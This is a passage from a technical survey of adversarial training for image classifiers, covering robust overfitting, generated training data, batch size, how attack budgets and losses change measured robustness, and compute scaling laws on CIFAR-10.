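Without generated images, early stopping added almost ten points. With 20 million generated images, it made no practical difference, and longer training helped, though the gains shrank quickly. Going from 400 epochs to 800 added 1.8 points at the last epoch, while going from 1,600 to 2,400 added 0.2 points for 50% more computation. Five repeats of a similar recipe had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the 0.2-point gain may be due to chance.

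A second set of experiments varied the size of the collection of generated images and kept training fixed at 400 epochs. Each epoch used 35,000 generated images, so every run drew 14 million in total. The average number of times the model trained on each generated image is therefore 14 million divided by the size of the collection.

| Generated images | Times the model saw each | Most robust epoch | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
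|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

As the collection grew, the most robust epoch moved towards the end of the run, and with 500,000 images robust overfitting disappeared. All these runs processed the same number of images on the same network, so the gain of more than 19 points at the last epoch required no extra computation beyond making the images.

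Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains beyond 500,000 images to the network's limited capacity, but the length of the run is another reason. A run that draws 14 million generated images can use at most 28% of a collection of 50 million, so most of the additional images were never used in training. The results for the largest collections are therefore weak evidence of how much those images could add in a longer run.

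Better generated images can also replace longer training. With one million images from a newer generator, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35% after 400 epochs. An earlier model with the same architecture needed 2,000 epochs and 100 million images from an older generator to reach 63.38%.

### Batch size at a fixed number of epochs

Changing the batch size does not change the computation per epoch. Pang and colleagues tested four batch sizes on CIFAR-10, training every model for 110 epochs. They first kept the learning rate at 0.1 and then scaled it in proportion to the batch size. They measured robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with five restarts.

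| Batch size | Updates | WideResNet-34-10, fixed rate | WideResNet-34-10, scaled rate | ResNet-18, fixed rate | ResNet-18, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 86,020 | 54.69% | 54.86% | 51.31% | 52.48% |
| 128 | 43,010 | 56.60% | – | 53.58% | – |
| 256 | 21,560 | 52.90% | 56.09% | 52.20% | 52.52% |
| 512 | 10,780 | 50.17% | 55.49% | 50.69% | 53.36% |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate lowered the larger network's robust accuracy by 6.4 points. Scaling the learning rate recovered 5.3 of those points. Clean accuracy stayed between 86.1% and 86.5% in all these runs, so tuning the batch size on clean images would not reveal the drop in robust accuracy.

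The linear scaling rule says that a developer who multiplies the batch size by *k* should multiply the learning rate η by *k* as well. Its justification compares *k* updates on small batches with one update on a batch *k* times as large:

$$\theta_{t+k} \;=\; \theta_t - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i \;\approx\; \theta_t - k\eta\,\bar g$$

*g*ᵢ is the gradient for the *i*-th small batch, and *ḡ* is the gradient averaged over all of them. If the gradients change little over those *k* updates, one large step gives about the same weights. Without scaling, batches of 512 give a quarter as many updates of the same nominal size. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, also acts a quarter as often. Pang and colleagues found separately that weaker weight decay makes robust overfitting worse.

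The fixed-rate results therefore mix the effect of large batches with the effect of making fewer updates. Fixing the number of updates would not give a clean comparison either, because a model with batches of 512 would need 440 epochs to make 43,010 updates, which takes four times the computation and leaves far more time for robust overfitting. Batches of 64 gave the most updates but a lower score than batches of 128, so more updates are not always better.

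The best batch size changed with more data. Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with five million generated images at a fixed learning rate of 0.2. AutoAttack accuracy rose with batch size, from 63.90% at 128 to 65.21% at 512 and 65.50% at 2,048. The run with the largest batches made about 9,800 updates, fewer than the model that did worst in Pang and colleagues' experiment, so a small number of updates does not by itself ruin robustness.

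Two other settings may have favoured large batches in this comparison. By Pang and colleagues' scaling, a learning rate of 0.2 suits batches of 256 and is double what it should be for batches of 128. The weight averaging also covers roughly the last 200 updates, which is half an epoch with batches of 128 and eight epochs with batches of 2,048. The differences between batch sizes are also small. Wang and colleagues report 65.21% for batches of 512 here, but 64.05% in the experiment on data size with the same batch size, number of epochs and number of generated images. That gap of 1.16 points, which may reflect a different share of original images, is almost as large as the whole gain from batches of 128 to 2,048.

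### What causes robust overfitting

The oldest explanation is a shortage of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple mathematical models. The experiments with generated images strongly support this explanation, but they do not show what goes wrong inside a network trained on too little data. Work from 2025 and 2026 offers several answers.

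Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute the loss of robustness in prolonged training to a particular set of training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds, and examined each at its most robust epoch. Under attack, all 60 models misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. They argue that a network of this size cannot learn to classify these images robustly from features that carry over to other images, and that if training continues, it memorises them by fitting accidental details, which an attacker can exploit on new images.

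They tested this by shuffling the labels of the hard images. The model still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on them during training, and its robustness on test images rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of easy images seriously damaged robustness. In another experiment, they replaced up to 20% of the easy images with hard ones, and robust overfitting grew worse as the share of replaced images increased.

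Their remedy also fits the explanation. In adversarial distillation, a student model learns to match the predictions of a robust teacher instead of fixed labels. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods:

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's average fall from best to last epoch | Student's final AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on the hard images | 66.10% | 7.23 points | 40.68% |
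| Uncertain on the hard images | 57.71% | 0.53 points | 50.59% |

The less robust teacher produced the more robust student, apparently because it did not push the student to fit images the student could not learn. The two teachers differ in other ways, but Lee and Chung found the same relation between uncertainty and student robustness across a larger group of teachers.

The theory behind this account is less convincing than the experiments. Lee and Chung prove that a two-layer network overfits when some training images contain a feature it cannot represent. The proof allows only a handful of such images, growing with the logarithm of the input size, but there were thousands in the experiments. The number of hard images also does not predict how much robustness a model loses. A WideResNet-28-10 had only 1,697, a third as many as the ResNet-18, yet Rice and colleagues' WideResNet lost 8.2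 points, more than the roughly 6.9 lost by Lee and Chung's ResNet-18.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that the model learns features shared by more than one class early in training and drops them later to reduce the loss further. For example, both automobiles and trucks have wheels. Wheels help to separate an automobile from a cat, but they also raise the score for "truck", which keeps the training loss above zero.

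Wei and colleagues measured how similar the features behind each pair of class scores were and added up the positive similarities. In a 200-epoch run, the total was 16.7 at epoch 10, when robust accuracy was 36.9%. It was 25.6 at epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked at 47.8%, and 9.0 at the end, when robust accuracy was 42.5%. Shared features and robustness both fell after epoch 108, but the final model was more robust than the one at epoch 10 despite a much lower total, so other factors also matter. Wei and colleagues did not test whether directly preserving shared features would prevent overfitting. They also expect memorisation to play a part, so their account is compatible with Lee and Chung's.

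Alternatively, the training objective may be wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, a method that gives the attacker and the model separate objectives instead of having the attacker maximize the same loss that the model minimizes. BETA-AT's best and last checkpoints performed about equally well, while standard methods declined after the first drop in the learning rate. However, its best checkpoint was only comparable to theirs, so BETA-AT removes the need for early stopping but does not improve peak robustness.

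Some mathematical bounds also get worse with training time. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, prove a bound for convex losses, such as logistic regression, that allows the gap between training and test performance to grow with the number of steps and the size of the perturbations. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derive an upper bound on the vulnerability of graph neural networks that loosens with every epoch. Neither result explains why a deep image classifier peaks and then declines, because a looser upper bound does not mean that the error rises.

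Memorisation of hard images is the best-supported explanation, since Lee and Chung changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change. In Wang and colleagues' 2,400-epoch run with generated images, the model trained on each original image about 480 times, including the hard ones, and lost no robustness. Without generated images, 400 passes over the same originals lowered robustness by almost ten points. Repetition is therefore harmful only when the network can fit all the images it trains on. Robust accuracy on the training set fell as Wang and colleagues added generated images, and Lee and Chung's students with an uncertain teacher also stopped short of fitting all their training images. Tracking the hard images through a run with generated data would show whether the network leaves them unmemorised.

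## How the evaluation attack's budget changes the score

The choice of attack can change a trained model's measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. Some of this comes from how long the attack runs. On some models, though, the loss and step size matter far more, and running an attack for longer with the wrong ones finds almost no additional adversarial examples.

### Iterations, restarts, step size and loss

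More iterations let PGD adjust the perturbation more times. Restarts repeat the search from new random points, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. Computation grows in proportion to both, so five runs of 100 iterations take 500 forward-backward passes per image. Changing the step size or the loss requires no extra passes.

Croce and Hein compared losses and step sizes for PGD, giving each setting the same budget of five 100-iteration runs. The table shows the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation limit ε of about 8/255. Cross-entropy (CE) is the standard training loss. Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss so that the scale of a model's outputs doesn't affect it.

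| Model | CE, steps of ε/4 | CE, steps of 2ε | DLR, steps of ε/4 | DLR, steps of 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.83% | 46.46% | 46.30% | 48.13% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 60.61% | 54.96% | 53.79% | 38.23% | 29.35% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.94% | 78.94% | 51.99% | 44.62% | 40.22% |

The four versions of PGD give results within 3.3 points of each other on Mądry's model, but they differ by 22 points on the model Wang and Zhang trained with their bilateral method. A step size of 2ε works best against Wang and Zhang's model and worst against Mądry's. A step that long moves almost every pixel value to one end of its allowed range, and Croce and Hein compare the result to an informed random search.

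The third model is so confident that its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, so changing the step size does not help. DLR avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

$$\text{DLR} \;=\; -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*ᵧ is the score of the correct class, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 8 and the next two classes score 5 and 2, DLR is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither DLR nor the model's decisions, but it raises the correct class's probability, which cross-entropy uses, from 95% to almost exactly 100%.

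Croce and Hein call the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength. They found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small. Across 43 models, switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy by 5.5 points in attacks with an adaptive step size. Adapting the step size lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with the best fixed size.

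### How AutoAttack spends its iterations

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks use Auto-PGD, its version of PGD with an adaptive step size. The targeted attacks run once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Runs | Iterations per run | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Auto-PGD with DLR, targeted | 9 | 100 | 1,800 |
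| FAB, targeted (seeks the smallest harmful change) | 9 | 100 | at least 1,800 |
| Square (random search without gradients) | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The last column counts forward and backward passes separately. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations, which for a 100-iteration run are 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

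Square uses more than half of the passes, but the nine targeted Auto-PGD runs cause most of the drop in accuracy on ordinary adversarially trained models. Those runs alone reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry's model to 44.28%, and the other three attacks removed only another 0.24 points. Square is included for exceptions such as a defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes the classifier discontinuous. Square reduced that defence's robust accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for the best gradient-based attack.

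AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, so it needs more passes on a more robust model, where more images withstand the early attacks and go on to the later ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted the passes on 13 models. The averages ranged from 192 per image for a model with no robustness to 6,691 for a model with 67.8% robustness. These figures imply almost 9,800 passes for an image that withstands every attack. The table's total is 8,800, and the difference probably comes from FAB, which needs more than two passes per iteration.

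Evaluating a model with 51% robust accuracy took 5,074 passes per image. The whole CIFAR-10 test set would take about 51 million passes, roughly as much computation as 38 epochs of ten-step TRADES training on the same network. A 50-step PGD attack uses 100 passes on an image that resists it.

Running more iterations of a single attack is not a good substitute for this variety. AutoAttack lowered the published score of every model but one. That model's original evaluation had used 180 PGD restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 iterations per image, and reported 52.81%. AutoAttack reached 52.84% with 1,900 gradient iterations and Square's 5,000 queries.

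### A ranking that more iterations do not correct

The FastAT results on CIFAR-10 include a reversal that longer PGD attacks would not have shown. Pan and Yao tested each model with 10, 20 and 50 PGD iterations and with AutoAttack. PGD-AT is their multi-step baseline without weight averaging, and SSAT is a single-step method from 2021.

| Method | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
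| PGD-AT | 48.35% | 46.74% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.70% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
| SSAT's lead (points) | +4.05 | +4.96 | +5.15 | −6.00 |

Increasing the attack from 10 to 50 iterations widened SSAT's lead, because SSAT lost 0.9 points of accuracy and PGD-AT lost 2.0. Someone checking whether the attack had converged would therefore have trusted the SSAT score more. AutoAttack then lowered SSAT's accuracy by another 13.1 points and PGD-AT's by another 2.0.

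SSAT's AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.55 points over three seeds, so all three runs must have finished well below their PGD scores, and one collapsed run cannot explain the drop. Accuracy under a separate test, CR Attack, was almost the same, at 38.32%. But the effect seems specific to CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack was slightly smaller for SSAT than for PGD-AT, and SSAT ranked lower under every attack.

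Choosing checkpoints by their PGD-10 accuracy may have made things worse, because that rule rewards any epoch at which PGD happens to work badly.

### Unfinished searches and misleading gradients

A robust accuracy can be too high because the attack stopped before it finished searching. It can also be too high because the gradients lead the attack away from harmful changes, and the attack then fails however long it runs. Researchers call this second problem gradient masking or obfuscation.

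*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence whose original evaluation probably stopped its attacks too early. That evaluation used three PGD-like attacks with ten iterations and a step size of ε/10. Ten such steps add up to ε, so an attack starting from the clean image could reach the perturbation limit only if it never changed direction. The paper's first hypothesis was that more iterations would break the defence.

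*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends checks for both problems:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Double the iterations | Accuracy falls further | Unfinished search |
| Try other step sizes | Accuracy is lower at another size | Either |
| Compare one step with many | One step does better than many | Misleading gradients |
| Run an attack without gradients | It fools images that gradient attacks miss | Misleading gradients |
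| Raise the perturbation limit far above normal | Accuracy stays above chance | Either |

Evaluators sometimes wrongly use the first check to rule out gradient obfuscation. *MemLoss* (2025) concludes that its model is free of obfuscation because robust accuracy fell only from 52.23% to 52.13% when PGD went from 40 iterations to 200, and extra restarts also changed little. This suggests that PGD had finished, but SSAT's scores were nearly as flat, falling 0.24 points between 20 and 50 iterations. *MemLoss* also uses AutoAttack, which provides much better evidence.

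*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that accuracy levelled off between 500 and 1,000 attack iterations, that multi-step attacks were stronger than FGSM, and that attacks without access to the model's gradients were weaker than those with it.

Even the gradient-free check can miss a large error. Against the Wang and Zhang model in the first table, Square left 64.22% robust accuracy and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 59.09%. The model passes the check on these averages because the gradient-based attack was stronger, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.35%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises comparing the attacks image by image, which might have exposed the error. Changing the loss would certainly have exposed it, since targeted DLR lowered robust accuracy to 33.61%.

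Misleading gradients and too small a budget can affect the same evaluation. Square exposed the misleading gradients in Xiao and colleagues' discontinuous classifier, but its budget of 5,000 queries and one run was too small. Raising this to 10,000 queries and ten restarts lowered robust accuracy from 20.44% to 8.0%, measured on 500 images. AutoAttack's 18.50% was therefore much too high.

For SSAT, misleading gradients are the most likely explanation, because PGD had almost stopped making progress. Pan and Yao do not report results for AutoAttack's four parts separately, so it is unclear whether the change of loss, the targeting or the random search made the difference. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) describes a more direct diagnosis, which uses six automatic indicators to check the attack's optimisation and identify a fix for each kind of failure.

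### Stopping PGD early without weakening it

The usual advice is to run PGD for at least 1,000 iterations. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that often most of these iterations exactly repeat earlier ones.

A pixel that starts at 120 and moves in steps of 2 can reach its upper limit of 128. If the gradient there is negative, the value drops to 126, and if the gradient at 126 is positive, it returns to 128. Once all the pixels return to a combination of values that PGD has already visited, the attack computes the same gradients and repeats the same steps, so no later iteration can reach a new image.

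Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint, or hash, of each perturbation and end the attack when a hash repeats. They also end it as soon as the model makes a mistake, which three popular attack libraries do not do. Successful attacks took a median of two or three iterations.

In a test of 12 models with a limit of 1,000 iterations, robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection. The savings below are relative to PGD that already stops when it finds an adversarial example.

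| Model | Dataset | Robust accuracy | Median iterations on images that resist | Fewer iterations | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 82 | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 578 | 41.7% | 40.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 34 | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 1,000 | 1.7% | −1.9% |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 442 | 45.8% | 35.4% |
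| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 33 | 96.4% | 93.2% |

Checking whether PGD had entered a cycle cut the iterations required to about a tenth or less for eight of the 12 models. In the worst case, PGD rarely entered a cycle, and the check made the run slightly slower. With a limit of 100 iterations, the saving was still 20–60% in several cases.

Once PGD enters a cycle on an image, more iterations cannot help, so there is no need to test convergence by doubling them. The image may still be vulnerable, because misleading gradients may have caused the cycle, and an attack with a different loss or starting point could succeed. Stopping at a cycle works only with a fixed step size, no momentum and a model that always gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot shorten Auto-PGD.

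Doldo and colleagues' further claim that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD is doubtful. They report 69.35% robust accuracy for Carmon2019 under five Auto-PGD runs of 100 iterations with cross-entropy, but Croce and Hein measured 61.47% for what appears to be the same model and attack. The two papers' plain PGD scores agree to within 0.2 points, so the problem is probably in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD.

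### Fewer images or fewer steps

Evaluators often save time by testing on part of the test set. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, and Scionis and colleagues use 1,000 for each model. If a model's robust accuracy is *p* and the evaluator tests *n* random images, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than this suggests, because images that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. The last column assumes that the models disagree on 10% of the images.

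| Images | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 | 0.3 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | ±2.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 1.0 |

Reported scores can be off by almost two percentage points. Croce and Hein measured 49.25% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-50 by Engstrom and colleagues, using all 10,000 test images. Scionis and colleagues report 51.0% on 1,000 images for what seems to be the same model.

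Cutting the number of attack steps can only raise the score, and it may raise some models' scores more than others'. Error bars computed from the number of images don't include this error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests on a quarter of the images, which doubles the standard error, and uses 40 steps instead of 100. It also leaves out FAB.

The justification for using fewer steps is that attacks usually succeed quickly on vulnerable images and gain little from more steps on the rest. Doldo and colleagues' median of two or three iterations supports this. Auto-PGD also sets its step-size schedule according to the total number of iterations, so a 40-step run shrinks its steps sooner instead of stopping partway through a longer schedule.

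Leaving out FAB is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained models. On Mądry's model, FAB alone left 44.75% accuracy, making it a slightly weaker attack than targeted Auto-PGD. But on the Wang and Zhang model, FAB was the strongest of the four attacks, leaving 31.19%. These shortcuts are therefore safest for models whose gradients an evaluator has already checked with the full attack.

### Is a fixed number of iterations fair?

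When every model faces the same attack, developers cannot pick settings that favour their own defence, and readers can compare scores from different papers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* defends its reduced attack partly on the ground that all its models faced the same one. Unequal effort can also be unfair. Each additional attack can only lower a score, so a model may look worse simply because it was attacked more.

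The objection to a fixed iteration limit is that it does not test all models equally thoroughly. In the cycle-detection table, PGD had typically stopped reaching new points by iteration 33 on one model but was still reaching them at iteration 1,000 on another. New points are not necessarily more harmful, so these numbers only roughly indicate how many iterations an attack needs on each model. A limit of 100 would allow most searches to finish on the first model but cut off most on the second. Models with random components also need more computation per step. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each update on most such models, and lowered the robust accuracy of one defence, by Yang and colleagues, from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

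A fairer standard would be to run each attack until more computation no longer improves it, using several losses and at least one attack without gradients. But evaluators would then have to decide when to stop, which brings back some of the discretion that fixed settings remove. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. This addresses both concerns, because everyone runs the same attack first and the failed checks show where to look further.

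Scionis and colleagues build sets of gradient-based attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image, with each larger set extending the previous one. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, tripling the passes lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points on their eight held-out CIFAR-10 models. They acknowledge that the sets are unreliable for evaluating defences that obscure gradients, because the sets contain no gradient-free attacks.

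An attack with a small budget can still be enough to reject a weak model. In one comparison, a candidate had 36.0% robust accuracy after 4,000 passes, and an established model had 66.7% after 12,000. More passes could only lower the candidate's score, so the evaluator could stop at 4,000 and save two-thirds of the computation.

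## Total training compute and the limits of scaling

A developer with ten times as much compute can train a larger network, show it more images or attack each image for longer. Two teams have trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 models to measure how robust accuracy changes with compute, and both found that it rises slowly. The second team also found that earlier recipes used compute inefficiently because their networks were too large for the amount of training data.

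### How accuracy grew across 320 models

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets with between 36 million and 266 million parameters (weights). They varied the loss, the activation function and the number of training attack steps (*K* = 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10), and trained for either 100 epochs or, with weight averaging, 400. Some runs added one million synthetic images. They sorted the runs into 19 bins by training FLOPs, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each bin and fitted a power law:

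$$\text{accuracy} \;=\; 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The constant matches the reported results if the FLOPs are in trillions. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which raises 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute.

That last figure is very uncertain because the published exponent has only one significant digit. Those ten points would take about 30,000 times the compute if the exponent were 0.015, and about 24 trillion times if it were 0.005. The curve also covers only a hundredfold range of compute, and the team lacked the resources for repeated runs to estimate the random variation.

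To see which choices mattered most, Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a second model, built from small decision trees, that predicts AutoAttack accuracy from the recipe. It predicted well on recipes left out of the fitting. The three most useful inputs were whether the run used synthetic data, which loss it used and how many parameters the network had; the number of attack steps was not among them. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference in runs without synthetic data but mattered less in runs with it, where network size mattered more.

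The ranking has two weaknesses. Only the 400-epoch runs used weight averaging, so the analysis cannot separate its effect from that of longer training. How useful an input is for prediction also depends on the range of values tested, so a wider range of attack steps or network sizes might have changed the ranking.

Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a leading result. Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-70-16 trained for 400 epochs with ten-step TRADES and a million synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% with the same recipe, and their best model of any kind reached 60.14%. They had written their own code, and checking it against the released code did not explain the gap, so they suspected that such recipes depend on small details of the setup.

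This shortfall would leave the exponent unchanged if it lowered every model's accuracy by the same proportion. If it affected only the runs that used the most compute, correcting it would roughly double the exponent, to about 0.02. Accuracy would still grow slowly with compute, but raising it from 60% to 70% would take thousands of times as much compute instead of millions.

### A formula that includes data quality

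Bartoldson and colleagues varied the amount of data much more widely. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They used nearly every image only once, so a larger dataset always meant more distinct images.

The study also varied image quality by using different generators and different numbers of generation steps. It measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match. The datasets' FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

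Their main formula predicts a model's loss on attacked test images from its number of parameters *N*, its number of training samples *D* and the FID:

$$L \;=\; \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E', \qquad B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}, \quad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. *E′* is the loss that remains however large both become, and it rises as image quality falls. The fitted constants are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, *E* = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first five constants using 40 runs on their best images, then fitted ε and ζ using runs on three other datasets. The formula predicted the losses on two datasets they had left out of the fit.

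A second fit converts loss to robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives a score about one point higher than AutoAttack:

$$\text{accuracy} \;=\; 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

### Dividing a fixed amount of compute

Training these models takes very close to 7,822 × *N* × *D* operations. The constant is the product of the 27 forward passes per image that ten-step TRADES requires and the about 290 operations per parameter in each pass. The per-parameter figure is so large because a convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image.

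Minimising the loss for a given amount of compute gives the best division:

$$N^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.48}, \qquad D^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.52}$$

A developer with ten times the compute should make both the network and the dataset about three times as large. With the worst images, the network should grow faster than the dataset, because adding bad images helps less than enlarging the network. A simpler fit for these images gave exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for data.

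The previous record-holding model, from Wang and colleagues, was far from this division, with 267 million parameters trained on 100 million samples. For the same compute, the constants above suggest about 93 million parameters and 290 million samples. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network with that much compute, then a much larger model with about seven times the compute. The table shows the formula's predictions for all three models, assuming an FID of 1.65 and using a sample count for the larger Bartoldson model estimated from its compute.

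| Model | Parameters | Samples | Loss from network size | Loss from limited data | Floor | Predicted, PGD | Measured, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 70.8% | 70.69% |
| Same compute, smaller network | 79 million | about 340 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| Seven times the compute | 366 million | 500 million | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% | 73.71% |

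The predictions are slightly low for the two new models, since AutoAttack should give lower scores than PGD. Both models trained on some original CIFAR-10 images as well as synthetic ones, which may explain the difference.

Dividing the compute better accounted for 0.9 points of the three-point improvement over the old record, and using more compute accounted for the other 2.1. Bartoldson and colleagues also beat the old record with 20% less training compute, using a smaller network that needs less than a third as much compute for each prediction. Developers can reduce the compute per prediction further by halving the best network size and compensating with more data, which takes only about 10% more training compute.

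### The plateau near 90%

The floor accounts for about 80% of the remaining loss in the third row of the table. By the fitted curve, another tenfold increase in compute would add about 2.4 points of accuracy, and the next one about 1.8.

The predicted plateau near 90% assumes perfect synthetic images. With an FID of zero and unlimited parameters and data, the predicted loss falls to *E* = 0.48, which converts to 89.8% accuracy. With the best generator Bartoldson and colleagues had, the loss floor is 0.561 and the accuracy ceiling is about 84%, so no amount of compute would reach 90% without better images. They also fitted a more complex formula, which predicts a loss floor of 0.52 with perfect images, or about 87% accuracy.

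They estimated that reaching human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 700 million times the compute of their best model, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. Under the published constants, this budget corresponds to a network of about three trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images, with an accuracy of 88.7%, so the estimate is best read as the point where the curve is almost flat.

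These numbers extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The conversion from loss to accuracy is based on models with predicted losses of at least 0.73, but the plateau estimate applies it at 0.48. A small departure from that linear relationship would move the plateau by several points. The prediction for the next tenfold increase in compute is much safer, because the formula was already tested at several times the compute of the runs used to fit it (third row of the table).

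### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

A floor in the loss could come from a flaw in the formula or from test images that nobody can classify correctly. To investigate, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify each attacked image, and the three people then tried the clean versions.

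The people named about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, 25 percentage points lower than for the clean versions. Some of the attacked images no longer showed the labelled class. In one, a horse looked like a different animal, although no pixel value had changed by more than 8 levels. A model that labels such an image by what it now looks like is marked wrong, even if most people would choose the same label.

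The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters named the right class, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object.

| Test images | Best model | Model's correct answers plus the average person's |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
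| The 9,273 without invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The human score of 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both figures. This support is weak because they assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model got right, although the attack searched only for changes that fooled the model. Searching for changes that fool people would lower the human score. The predicted plateau also differs by three points between the two formulas.

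Removing invalid images can only raise the model's score, because the team looked for them only among the images the model got wrong. Attacking a different model would produce different images, so a fair benchmark would have to check validity separately for each model. That takes a lot of human work. The three raters here all came from the team that built the model.

Still, the basic finding seems sound. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows an attack within the same limit that makes a house look like a road. The paper supports a contested defence against published attacks, which could bias it towards calling successful attacks harmless, but the example fits what Bartoldson and colleagues saw. They also found that the ten-step attack used in training can produce invalid images. In one case it turned a horse into something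 between a horse and a dog, which the model was then trained to label as a horse.

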